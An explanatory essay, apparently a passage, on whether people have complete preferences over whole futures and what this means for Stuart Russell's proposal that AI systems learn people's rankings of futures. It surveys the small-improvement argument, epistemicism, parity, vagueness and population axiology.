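# Incomplete preferences and incommensurable futures: do people have a total ranking for AI to learn?

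## What would it mean to rank every possible future?

In decision theory, a person has complete preferences if, for any two options, they prefer one or are indifferent between them. Someone who compares two job offers, prefers neither, and yet would not call them equally good has incomplete preferences. Economists usually assume completeness because it lets them describe everything a person wants with one scale of numbers. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether people's preferences are in fact complete. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because one prominent account of what AI systems should do for people defines a person's objectives as preferences over entire futures.

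### Russell's definition

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and a machine optimises it. People can rarely write their objectives down completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will pursue the wrong thing effectively. Russell proposes building machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. He uses "objectives" to mean "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

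A complete future, or whole future, is a course of events from now on, specified in every respect the person cares about. An action almost never determines which future will happen, so choosing an action almost always means choosing a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation with a 90 per cent chance of success is choosing a lottery in which some futures follow a successful operation and others follow a failed one.

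Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, puts the idea less formally. He imagines that you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead, detailed enough to be a virtual experience of it. He holds that you could then say either which life you prefer or that you are indifferent, and he allows no third answer.

Each ranking covers one person's preferences. When the magazine editor Nathan Gardels wrote that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples, Russell replied, in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows of in the field wants to install a universal set of values. A machine would learn a separate model for each person, billions of them if necessary, and use it to predict which life that person would prefer. Separate models account for differences between people, though the machine must still trade one person's preferences off against another's. They don't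 help when a person has watched both films and cannot say which life they prefer.

### What a machine does with the ranking

Russell's formal model is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world. The robot's task is to maximise the human's reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to how well things go for the human, but only the human knows this function. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises those probabilities based on what the human does. Almost any behaviour can count as evidence, and Russell's examples include choices, commands, requests and inaction.

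Russell mentions an oncologist who is considering an amputation and wants to know how the patient weighs mobility against life expectancy. A machine advising the oncologist might begin with two hypotheses, one that the patient would give up several years of life to keep the leg and one that the patient would give up hardly any. If the patient has already turned down a drug that prolongs life but confines people to bed, the first hypothesis becomes more probable. The machine can then make a recommendation about the amputation, a decision the patient has never faced, because the ranking that explains the earlier choice also covers the new one.

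Assuming a complete ranking also lets the machine recognize mistakes. Russell points out that a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that a chess player who lost through a bad move wanted to lose. Methods for learning preferences therefore allow for error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. Under this model, a person who wavers has a definite ranking but follows it imperfectly.

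Russell notes that researchers have extended assistance games to humans who do not know their own preferences. The humans in these games still have a reward function, though they have yet to discover it.

### Total rankings and rankings with gaps

A person weakly prefers x to y if they like x at least as much as y. If they weakly prefer x to y but not y to x, they prefer x to y. If they weakly prefer each to the other, they are indifferent. If they weakly prefer neither to the other, the options are incomparable for them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) uses "incomparable" in this neutral sense, which leaves open why neither weak preference holds.

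A total ranking of possible futures is a preference relation that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two futures x and y, a person likes x at least as much as y, y at least as much as x, or both. Transitivity means that a person who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z.

Indifference in this sense is more demanding than a shrug. It means that the person holds two options exactly equal, so that any improvement to one of them, however small, makes it the preferred one. (Philosophers have built a test for incomparability on this feature.)

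Suppose a person could have either of two whole futures, A or B. A offers more liberty and less security than B. In A, the state leaves private messages alone and rarely stops anyone in the street, but the person is more likely to be robbed or attacked. In B, the person is safer but more closely watched. A third future, A+, is the same as A except that it has slightly more liberty. A person who cares about liberty prefers A+ to A. It is much less obvious how B compares with either, and the table shows three possibilities.

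| | A+ and A | A+ and B | A and B | Utility numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ranking, no ties | prefers A+ | prefers A+ | prefers B | A+ 3, B 2, A 1 |
| Total ranking with a tie | prefers A+ | prefers A+ | indifferent | A+ 2, A 1, B 1 |
| Incomplete ranking | prefers A+ | incomparable | incomparable | none |

A ranking with ties is still total, because a tie is a judgment about how two options compare. The person in the last row is clear about how A+ compares with A but has no such judgment about B. Incomplete preferences are usually like this, with firm judgments about some pairs and none about others.

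Completeness rules out many possible preferences. Three options admit 13 total rankings, counting those with ties, and another 16 that are transitive but leave at least one pair unranked. With four options, the figures are 75 and 280. These counts don't show which rankings people have, but they make it odd to treat completeness as a formality.

### Why one utility function leaves no room for gaps

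A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a person likes x at least as much as y exactly when x's number is at least as high as y's. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, with one larger than the other, so anyone whose preferences fit a single utility function has complete preferences.

The last row of the table shows the difficulty. Suppose the function gives A the number 1 and A+ the number 1.1. If B gets more than 1, the function ranks it above A, and if B gets less than 1.1, the function ranks it below A+. Any number meets at least one of these conditions, and the person accepts neither ranking, so a finer scale would not help.

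When a person chooses between lotteries, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose three futures have utilities 10, 6 and 0. An even chance of the best or the worst has an expected utility of 5, so the person should take the middle future for certain. If the middle future had a utility of 4 instead, the person should gamble, although the order of the three futures would be the same. A machine that has to act under uncertainty needs to know the sizes too, which is why Russell's definition includes lotteries. Completeness then has to hold for every pair of lotteries as well as every pair of futures.

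The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They proved that a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms ranks those lotteries by expected utility. Russell gives transitivity as his example of an axiom when he summarises the theorem. Another axiom, completeness, requires that a person either prefer one of any two alternatives or find them equally desirable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it conceivable, and perhaps more realistic, that a person could sometimes do neither. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) counts them among the many authors who saw early on that people cannot always compare their alternatives. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 worked out what remains of the theory without completeness, called it "perhaps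 the most questionable" of the axioms.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the usual defence of assuming complete preferences, which is that "people, in the end, make choices". A person who has to live in A or B will end up in one of them. This defence suits the idea that a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses. Lederman contrasts this revealed preference with psychological preference, a state of mind that is natural to think of as incomplete. Russell's definition is closer to the psychological idea. He says that a preference with no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless, but he treats choices as evidence of preferences, and people can choose one option without preferring it.

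The statistician Leonard Savage took another approach in 1954. After discussing how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, he settled on a relation that he read as "is not preferred to". Since nobody prefers x to y and also y to x, this relation always holds in at least one direction, so it is complete. But the person in the table's last row does not prefer A+ to B, and does not prefer B to A, but does prefer A+ to A. For this person, Savage's relation is not transitive, so there is still no total ranking.

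In many everyday cases, people neither have nor need complete preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. A diner can order a meal without ranking the whole menu. Russell's definition requires far more complete preferences than everyday choices like this one do.

### Incommensurable, incomparable, or merely unknown

Liberty and security are a standard example of values that people call incommensurable, but the word has no settled meaning. Philosophers have used it for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) has changed its usage. Its 2021 revision recommended the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, which measures how much better one thing is than another. Its 2025 revision applies the word to any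 two items when neither is better and they are not equally good.

The older, narrower meaning of "incommensurable" comes from geometry and is more useful here. The Greeks found that no length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so things can be ordered even when they have no common measure.

The same holds for values. There may be no common unit for an hour's freedom from surveillance and a lower risk of robbery, but a person may still be able to rank the futures that contain them. Almost anyone would accept a tiny loss of security for a vast gain in liberty, and can know this without an exchange rate between the two. Incommensurability is a relation between values, such as liberty and security, while incomparability is a relation between options, such as A and B, when they are compared overall.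 Everyone can see that A has more liberty and B more security, but the person in the table's last row has no judgment about how they compare overall. If two options are incomparable, no common scale can measure them both, since a scale would put them in order. But people can often rank options that involve incommensurable values.

Chang and the Encyclopedia use "incomparable" in a stronger sense, to mean that no positive comparative relation holds between two things. Strict incomparability, as a philosophical thesis, is one of several rival explanations for why a person might answer no twice.

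A comparison between two options may stay unresolved because of ignorance. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists some ordinary reasons for this: the properties of the options are obscure, or working out the answer would take too long or cost too much. A person who has not read the employment contract cannot yet say which job is preferable, and reading it may settle the matter. Some philosophers think that all apparent incomparability comes from ignorance, and that with enough knowledge we could rank every pair of options.

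Russell's two films can help distinguish two kinds of hesitation, although he did not design them for that. If someone hesitates between A and B beforehand but has a clear preference once the films supply the missing information, the hesitation came from ignorance, and a machine could reasonably try to predict that preference. The case is harder if the viewer has watched both lives in full, missed nothing and is in no hurry, but still prefers neither and would not call them equal.

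### The objection

If there are such viewers, they don't have the kind of objectives Russell wants machines to learn, because he defines a person's objectives as preferences that answer the film question for every pair of futures. For some pairs these viewers have no answer, so a machine could not learn one however much evidence it gathered. Making the machine uncertain about the objective, which is Russell's remedy for many other problems, would not help here, because the robot in the basic assistance game assigns probabilities to reward functions, and every one of them ranks A against B.

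Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a version of this objection to AI alignment in general, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They argue that the field's dominant methods represent people by reward or utility functions, and so assume complete preferences and do not account for the possibility that human values are incommensurable. The objection about completeness is the one that threatens Russell's definition, which could still hold if people had incommensurable values but could rank the futures in which those values conflict.

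Russell could reply that completeness is an idealisation. *Human Compatible* already grants that the notion of a preference is idealised and fails to match reality in several ways. Its example is that preferences change as people grow up, and gaps in preferences could be another. Later, the book compares the assumption that humans are rational to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid. No real beam is, but the engineer's results still hold when the forces would bend it only slightly. Under heavy compression they may not, because a slight bend can increase the sideways force, which bends the beam further, until the structure fails. Completeness could be either sort of idealisation, depending on how often people lack a ranking and how differently a machine would have to behave if it stopped assuming they had one.

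## What shows that two options are incomparable and not equally good?

Indifference and incomparability can both feel like having no preference, so asking people how they feel doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Philosophers instead improve one option slightly and check whether the person now prefers it, as someone who considered the original options exactly equal would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the small-improvement argument to a hint in Savage's 1954 book and to a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa took it up in 1974, in a passage that Raleigh quotes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. De Sousa imagines a woman who prefers neither $1,000 to her virtue nor her virtue to $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000. If she were indifferent between $1,000 and her virtue, she would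 have to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, and she doesn't. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives were incomparable for her.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the test its best-known form in 1986. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly more successful legal career would not seem better than the musical one either. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named this the small-improvement argument and illustrated it with a choice between corporate law and philosophy, where the improvement is an extra $1,000 for the lawyer.

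In a case philosophers often discuss, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France could either escape to England and join the Free French Forces or stay with his mother, who badly needed him. Suppose he prefers neither option, and then learns of a slightly safer route to England. If he had valued the two options exactly equally, this improvement would be enough to make him prefer going, but it would be strange if it settled the matter.

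With A for the legal career, A+ for the legal career with the extra $1,000, and B for philosophy, the argument runs as follows:

1. The person prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. The person prefers A+ to A.
3. The person does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If someone prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, they prefer A+ to B.
5. So the person is not indifferent between A and B.

Steps 1 and 5 together make A and B incomparable for this person.

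Raz and Chang argue about which career is better, while de Sousa's argument follows the same steps but concerns what someone prefers. The difference matters because Sartre's student might judge that neither course is better and still want to stay. Russell's definition concerns preferences, so de Sousa's version is directly relevant to it. Most of the rival explanations come from philosophers writing about value, and applying them to what a person wants takes a further step.

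### The premise that does the work

The first three steps are the person's judgments. Step 4 is a general principle, which economists call PI-transitivity because it combines a preference (P) with an indifference (I). The argument needs this principle, which follows from ordinary transitivity.

Raleigh discusses a version of the argument in which Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter try to do without the principle and never mention transitivity. They suppose that A equals B, replace B with A in step 3, and conclude that the person does not prefer A+ to A, which contradicts step 2. Logic alone would allow this replacement if A and B were the same career, but "equals" here means only that the person is indifferent between two different careers. The replacement therefore needs the substantive assumption that equally good options can stand in for each other in every comparison, and Raleigh points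 out that PI-transitivity follows from that assumption.

Raleigh also shows that the same three judgments count against PI-transitivity if we assume completeness instead. Since the person prefers neither A nor B, completeness implies that they are indifferent. They also prefer A+ to A without preferring A+ to B, so PI-transitivity is false. The three judgments, completeness and PI-transitivity therefore cannot all hold, and the argument gives no reason to drop completeness in particular. Raleigh calls the argument a red herring for this reason, although his own "weak intuitions" favour keeping transitivity.

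Transitivity fails in some cases. Suppose someone likes sweet coffee but cannot taste a difference of 50 grains of sugar. They may be indifferent between cups with 100 and 150 grains, and between cups with 150 and 200, but still prefer the cup with 200 to the cup with 100. These are the judgments in steps 1 to 3, yet nobody would call the cups incomparable. The drinker is indifferent because they cannot taste the difference between the middle cup and either of the others. Someone choosing between law and philosophy, by contrast, can see how the careers differ and has noticed the extra $1,000.

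van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly what such arguments need. They consider three small changes to A, of which an improvement is only one.

| Change to A | The person's judgments | What the argument needs for these three options |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | prefers the new option to A, but not to B | if x is preferred to y, and y and z are equal, x is preferred to z |
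| Slightly worse | prefers A to the new option, but does not prefer B to it | if x and y are equal, and y is preferred to z, x is preferred to z |
| Different but no better or worse | is indifferent between the new option and A, but ranks it above or below B | if x and y are equal, and y and z are equal, x and z are equal |

In each row the person also prefers neither A nor B. Their example of the last row is a music lover who prefers neither a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* nor the first of Bob Dylan's 2009 concerts in Amsterdam. She is indifferent between the two Dylan concerts, but she prefers the second to the opera because of one song. If her indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

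The conditions in the table are necessary and sufficient for concluding that A and B are the incomparable pair. The weaker conclusion that some pair among the three is incomparable requires Suzumura consistency, which forbids a chain of weak preferences from x to y when the person strictly prefers y to x.

If a person violates these conditions, their preferences could still be complete given the same judgments. They could be indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, yet prefer A+ to A. These preferences contain no strict cycle, and some option is always at least as good as the rest, so van Hees and colleagues argue that the judgments alone do not establish incompleteness.

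They do rule out a total ranking, however, because a total ranking must be transitive too. A and B would need the same utility number, and so would B and A+, yet A+ would need a higher number than A. Raleigh's reversal therefore doesn't help anyone who wants a machine to learn one utility function. To defend total rankings, one has to deny that the person's judgments are correct.

### Could the person simply not know?

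Donald Regan, a philosopher and legal scholar, argued this against Raz in 1989. He held that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all the judgments that the argument requires, and should conclude only that they are uncertain which option is better. This is epistemicism, the view that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, even when nobody can tell which. Applied to preferences, it implies that people have total rankings that they cannot fully know.

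Ignorance explains the small-improvement pattern well. If someone thinks either career might turn out better by the equivalent of $50,000 a year, a $1,000 raise makes law slightly more attractive but leaves them almost as unsure which career is better.

Chang considers this a powerful objection, and she first answers it with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Both drinks are in front of you and the question is only which tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that your memory of the coffee may fade by the time you taste the tea. Chang replies that the example could use two dresses, both in view at once.

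An epistemicist could concede the cases of drinks and dresses but maintain the view for careers, lives and social policies, where people have much less authority about what is better. Chang responds with an imagined committee that must choose between two philosophers, Aye and Bea, by the talent in their published work. The members read everything, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang holds that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that an epistemicist must explain why careful people so regularly make this mistake. It is not clear, though, that the committee can distinguish evidence of no difference from a failure to find a small one, which makes this case less persuasive than the coffee and tea.

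Her other reply does not depend on anyone's judgment about a particular pair. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that philosophy is clearly better, and the legal salary then rises a dollar at a time until law is clearly better. It seems that a single dollar could never change law from the worse career to the better one. If so, there must be some salary in between, say $90,000, at which neither is better. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, law would be better with 50 cents more and worse with 50 cents less. But those two salaries differ by only one dollar, which we assumed could not change law from worse to better. So the careers are not equal at $90,000 either.

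An epistemicist has to say that at some salary a single dollar does make the difference, though nobody could find out which salary. This is hard to believe, but the alternatives have a similar difficulty. If there is a definite range of salaries within which neither career is better, that range must begin at one particular dollar and end at another. Those two boundaries seem just as impossible to find as the epistemicist's one.

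### Strict incomparability

Raz took the judgments at face value. He held that neither career is better, that they are not equally good, and that no other comparison holds between them. The small-improvement argument is the main support for this view, but Raz also argued that some relationships depend on refusing comparisons. Someone offered money to leave their spouse for a month is likely to be indignant. Raz's explanation was that regarding companionship and money as incomparable is part of what it takes to have that kind of companionship. He did not say that companionship is worth more than money, because people who chose the money would then be acting against reason.

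Chang objects that incomparability would then depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also covers rather few cases. Someone choosing between philosophy and law can ask how much better law would have to pay without betraying philosophy, and Sartre's student could weigh his mother's needs against his country's without ceasing to be a good son.

Poor examples of a good thing raise a more general difficulty. A hopeless clarinettist who never finds work has a worse career than a successful lawyer, so the difference between music and law cannot by itself make two careers incomparable. Raz can accept this, but he then has to explain how the careers become incomparable as the clarinettist improves.

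### Parity

Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument rules out better, worse and equal, but denies that this makes options strictly incomparable. They may be on a par, which she proposes as a fourth way for two things to compare. To show that the proposal is more than a change of definition, she imagines philosophers who recognise only "better" and "worse". They would mistakenly call two equally good things incomparable because they had overlooked equality. Chang thinks that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" may have overlooked parity in the same way.

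Chang argues for this with the chaining argument. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo pass the small-improvement test for creativity, so that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Now imagine a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, who is very bad, each slightly worse than the last in one respect and otherwise the same. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang assumes that when two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart must therefore be comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, then with the next one up, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must.

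Chang limits the principle to comparisons that balance one consideration against another. Other comparisons follow a fixed rule. Suppose that well-being cannot be compared between people, and that one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. In the first state, you have 10 and I have 9. In the second, you have 9 and I have 10. These states are incomparable, but if your 9 rises to 10, the second state becomes better. The principle fails here because a small change makes an incomparable pair comparable, and Chang accepts that such cases may involve real incomparability.

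A series of small changes can also introduce a new consideration. If a lawyer's salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600, the lawyer joins the very rich at some point, and this may itself affect the comparison. Chang replies that she needs only one series in which this doesn't happen, and that the series of sculptors is one.

The main objection is that the chaining argument looks like the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but applying this rule often enough leads to calling a single grain a heap. Chang answers that "comparable" does not seem to be vague in the way "heap" is, because things cannot be more or less comparable. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument could be a sorites in another way, which Chang's defence does not address, and that this would explain why Chang's principle is so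 appealing.

Another problem is that the principle only rules out small changes that make comparable things incomparable. On Chang's own view, a small change must at some point take a sculptor from being less creative than Mozart to being on a par with him. If small changes can do that, it is unclear why they could never make a comparable sculptor incomparable with Mozart.

### Vagueness

In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Nicolas Espinoza argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know how many hairs they have. "Better" may be vague in the same way, so someone who denies that either career is better may be right only in the sense that neither is definitely better. But the argument is supposed to show that "better", "worse" and "equal" are all false of the two careers.

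The philosopher John Broome holds that all cases of this kind are cases of vagueness. He defends this view in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He uses a theory on which a vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, and borderline if it is true on some and false on others.

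Suppose people score careers for pay and for meaning, and the better career is the one with the higher weighted total. Pay should count for between 40 and 60 per cent of the total, but nothing fixes the weight more exactly. Philosophy scores 4 for pay and 8 for meaning. Law scores 4 for meaning and p for pay, where p can vary. Law has the higher total whenever the weight on pay is greater than 4/p.

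| Law's score for pay | Law wins if pay's weight is above | Share of admissible weights on which law wins | Is law better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 0% | definitely not |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | borderline |
| 8.2 | 49% | 56% | borderline |
| 9 | 44% | 78% | borderline |
| 10.5 | 38% | 100% | definitely |

This reproduces the small-improvement pattern. A legal career that scores 8.2 for pay is better than one that scores 8, whatever the weight, but neither is definitely better or worse than philosophy. The table also illustrates one of Broome's arguments. As the legal career improves, it seems to get closer to being better than philosophy, and vagueness explains this because law is better on more of the sharpenings. If it were definite throughout the middle range that neither career was better and that they were not equal, it would be harder to say what was changing.

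Broome once relied on a different argument, the collapsing principle. To explain it, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Suppose the orange is definitely not redder than one of these colours, C, but it is borderline whether C is redder than the orange. There is then more reason to call C the redder colour, and by the collapsing principle that is enough to make C definitely redder. Now suppose there were a zone of colours that were definitely neither redder than the orange, less red, nor equally red. Between that zone and the definitely redder colours there would be borderline ones like C. The principle would make all of these definitely redder, leaving no borderline cases. But "redder" plainly has borderline cases, so if the principle is true, there is no such zone.

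A counterexample from Elson has convinced Broome that the collapsing principle has exceptions. Elson prefers to spend his holidays in a large country, but does not care how large it is once it counts as large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France may or may not be better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better. But France is better only if it is large, and it is not definitely large. Broome thinks that the example depends on an unusual preference and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. He therefore treats the principle as evidence for his view, but no longer as a proof.

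Vagueness in a word also seems to be the wrong kind of explanation for why a choice is hard. If people began to apply "bald" to men with slightly more hair, a borderline man could become bald without losing any. It is hard to believe that a similar change in the use of "better" could make law the better career, or settle what Sartre's student should do.

### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, explains comparisons of value by what people may rationally prefer. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, one option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

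The weights in the table can also illustrate this account if they represent how much different people might reasonably care about pay, rather than different ways to make "better" precise. All of these people must prefer the better-paid legal career to the worse-paid one, but some may prefer philosophy to both, and others may prefer both to philosophy. A small raise need not change this, which explains the small-improvement pattern. The account also explains how two people in the position of Sartre's student could make opposite choices without either making a mistake.

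Rabinowicz's account allows for many more relations than Chang's four. A person can prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent between them or have no preference at all. One or more of these four attitudes could be permissible, in any combination, which gives 15 possible relations. Rabinowicz treats them as logical possibilities and accepts that some may never occur.

Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz have since treated comparability as a matter of degree, which they measure by the proportion of permissible preference orderings that agree about two options. When law scores 8 for pay, the orderings are split evenly between the two careers. When it scores 9, 78 per cent of them favour law, so the careers are closer to being fully comparable, although neither is better yet.

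Johan Gustafsson objects that the argument for parity applies to preferences as well as to values. De Sousa's woman was describing her own attitude, not what other people might reasonably prefer, and her attitude passed the small-improvement test. If Chang is right that this pattern can reveal a fourth relation between values, it should also be able to reveal a fourth attitude, besides preferring one option, preferring the other, and being indifferent. Rabinowicz allows people to have no preference, but lacking a preference is not the positive attitude that Chang's argument would support.

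### What each account leaves of a total ranking

On Raz's view and on Chang's, there is no total ranking of the options. They disagree about what an incomplete one leaves out. For Raz there is nothing to add about law and philosophy once someone has said that neither is better and they are not equal. For Chang there is a further fact, that they are on a par, and she thinks that even the incomplete rankings some decision theorists use fail to record it. (She also thinks that a person can commit to one of two options on a par and so gain a reason to choose it.)

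If "better than" is vague, each way of making it precise gives a total ranking, so it is definitely true that law is better than, worse than or exactly as good as philosophy. But none of the three is definitely true on its own, and there is no fact about which ranking is right. A machine could assign a probability to each ranking, as in an assistance game, but these probabilities would wrongly imply that one ranking is correct and that more evidence could identify it.

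If Rabinowicz is right, several total rankings may be permissible, and a person could have one of them. His account does not imply that everyone does, because having no preference may also be permissible. A machine would have to learn which ranking, if any, each person has, and could not infer it from what is valuable.

Only epistemicism guarantees that there is a single total ranking to find. It fits Russell's example of the two films, but it is harder to reconcile with his doubt about preferences that could never affect a choice. Anyone who shares that doubt and still defends a hidden ranking has to say what choice would reveal that the student slightly preferred England all along, when the student has thought as carefully as he can and still cannot say which option he prefers.

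## Are whole futures harder to compare than everyday options?

Philosophers have mostly tried the small-improvement test on drinks, careers and the choice facing Sartre's student. Russell's definition requires people to compare whole futures, which can differ in far more ways than two careers do, so gaps in their preferences might be much more common. On the other hand, a whole future is fully described, and some futures are so much better than others that nobody needs exact weights to rank them.

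### Many values at once

Everyday options usually lead to futures that are alike in almost every way. Someone choosing between tea and coffee can ignore the legal system and the climate, because these will be the same either way. A ranking of all whole futures also has to cover pairs that differ in nearly everything. One future may have more liberty and better medicine than another, but less equality and fewer surviving languages.

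Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to another. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who did most to popularise it, argued in The New York Review of Books that such values conflict. If people had complete liberty, he wrote, "the wolves would be free to eat the sheep", so complete liberty rules out complete equality. He thought justice also conflicts with mercy, and the pursuit of knowledge with happiness. If he was right, no future can have all of these in full, and two good futures may each lack something the other has.

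When people cannot have everything they value, they have to choose, but they may still be able to compare the options. A family that cannot afford both a holiday and a new roof may be sure which it needs more. Pluralists such as Berlin and Raz go further and deny that the competing values have a common measure, though people can often rank options without one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Griffin warned against mistaking irreplaceability for incomparability. Someone may clearly prefer two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla does not replace it. Most choices between whole futures would involve losses of this kind, so a feeling of loss is poor evidence that someone has no preference between them.

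### How often would every criterion agree?

Suppose a person judges futures by m criteria and accepts no trade-offs, so they prefer one future to another only if it is better on every criterion. Assume also that the criteria are independent and that there are no ties. If we pick two futures at random, the one that is better on the first criterion has an even chance of being better on each of the other m − 1, so the chance that it is better on all of them is (1/2)^(m−1). The person can therefore rank half of all pairs when there are two criteria, but only one pair in 512 when there are ten.

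Hardly anyone is this strict. Suppose instead that the person can't say exactly how much each criterion matters, but is sure that none matters more than twice as much as any other. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every win is by the same margin. With ten criteria, a future that wins on seven is then better whatever the exact weights, because even if each win counts for 1 and each loss counts for 2, it is ahead by 7 to 6. Six wins are not enough, because the future could be behind by 8 to 6.

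| Number of criteria | Pairs ranked if all criteria must agree | Pairs ranked if no criterion counts more than twice as much as another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 38% |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 34% |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 12% |

With ten criteria, accepting these rough trade-offs lets the person rank 176 times as many pairs. They still cannot rank about two-thirds of all pairs, but that figure depends on the criteria being independent. In practice, many criteria move together. A long war, for example, damages health, education, wealth and liberty. If each of the ten criteria has a 90 per cent chance of favouring the generally better future, all ten favour it about 35 per cent of the time, and at least seven do about 99 per cent of the time.

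The table also leaves out the size of each difference, and large differences can settle a comparison when the criteria disagree. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, gives an example in which only happiness and suffering make a life good or bad. Happiness gets 40 to 60 per cent of the weight, and suffering gets the rest. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high at every weight in this range and higher at one or more.

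Suppose a quiet life has 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while a turbulent life has 10 of happiness and 6 of suffering. If happiness has a weight of 40 per cent and suffering has the rest, the quiet life scores 1.0 and the turbulent one 0.4. At 60 per cent, the quiet life scores 2.0 and the turbulent one 3.6. Neither life scores higher across the whole range of weights, so they are incomparable. With 12 units of happiness, the turbulent life would score higher at every weight in the range. With these weights, two lives are incomparable only when the happier life's extra happiness is between two-thirds and one and a half times its extra suffering.

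### What a full description settles

People sometimes hesitate between everyday options because they don't know enough about them. A complete description of each future, such as Russell's films, would remove that ignorance. In this respect, whole futures are easier to compare than the options people usually face.

The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that this would be enough. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he considers two painful ordeals, one much longer and the other much more intense. He holds that there is no scale for weighing length against intensity, and that this imprecision "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". He thinks the same of choices between careers, decisions about having children, and choices between policies that help a few people greatly and policies that help many people slightly. The two ordeals involve only one kind of bad thing,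 pain, so imprecision does not require a conflict between values.

Parfit calls two things imprecisely equally good if neither is better and a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz interpret this as incommensurability. An epistemicist could reply that one of the two is slightly worse and nobody can tell which. A full description supplies facts, but this dispute is about how to weigh them. More detail may even make the weighing harder, because it brings in considerations that someone making an everyday choice would never consider.

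### Futures with different people

Two futures may also contain different numbers of people. Many people think that adding a person to the world is, over a wide range of lives, neither good nor bad in itself. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

*Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz, 2009) explains why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good" when we add a person to a population. Suppose a world contains only Adam and Eve, and we could add Cain with a wellbeing of either 1 or 3, both within the neutral range. The world where Cain has 3 is better than the world where he has 1, because he is better off and nobody is worse off. The two worlds therefore cannot both be exactly as good as the world without him. This is the small-improvement argument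 applied to adding a person instead of choosing a career. Anyone who thinks that several levels of wellbeing are neutral must accept either that some populations are incomparable or, as Broome does, that it is vague which is better.

Thornley shows how far this incomparability extends. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 4. We compare two populations by subtracting the same number in this range from each person's wellbeing and adding up the results. One population is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high for every number in the range.

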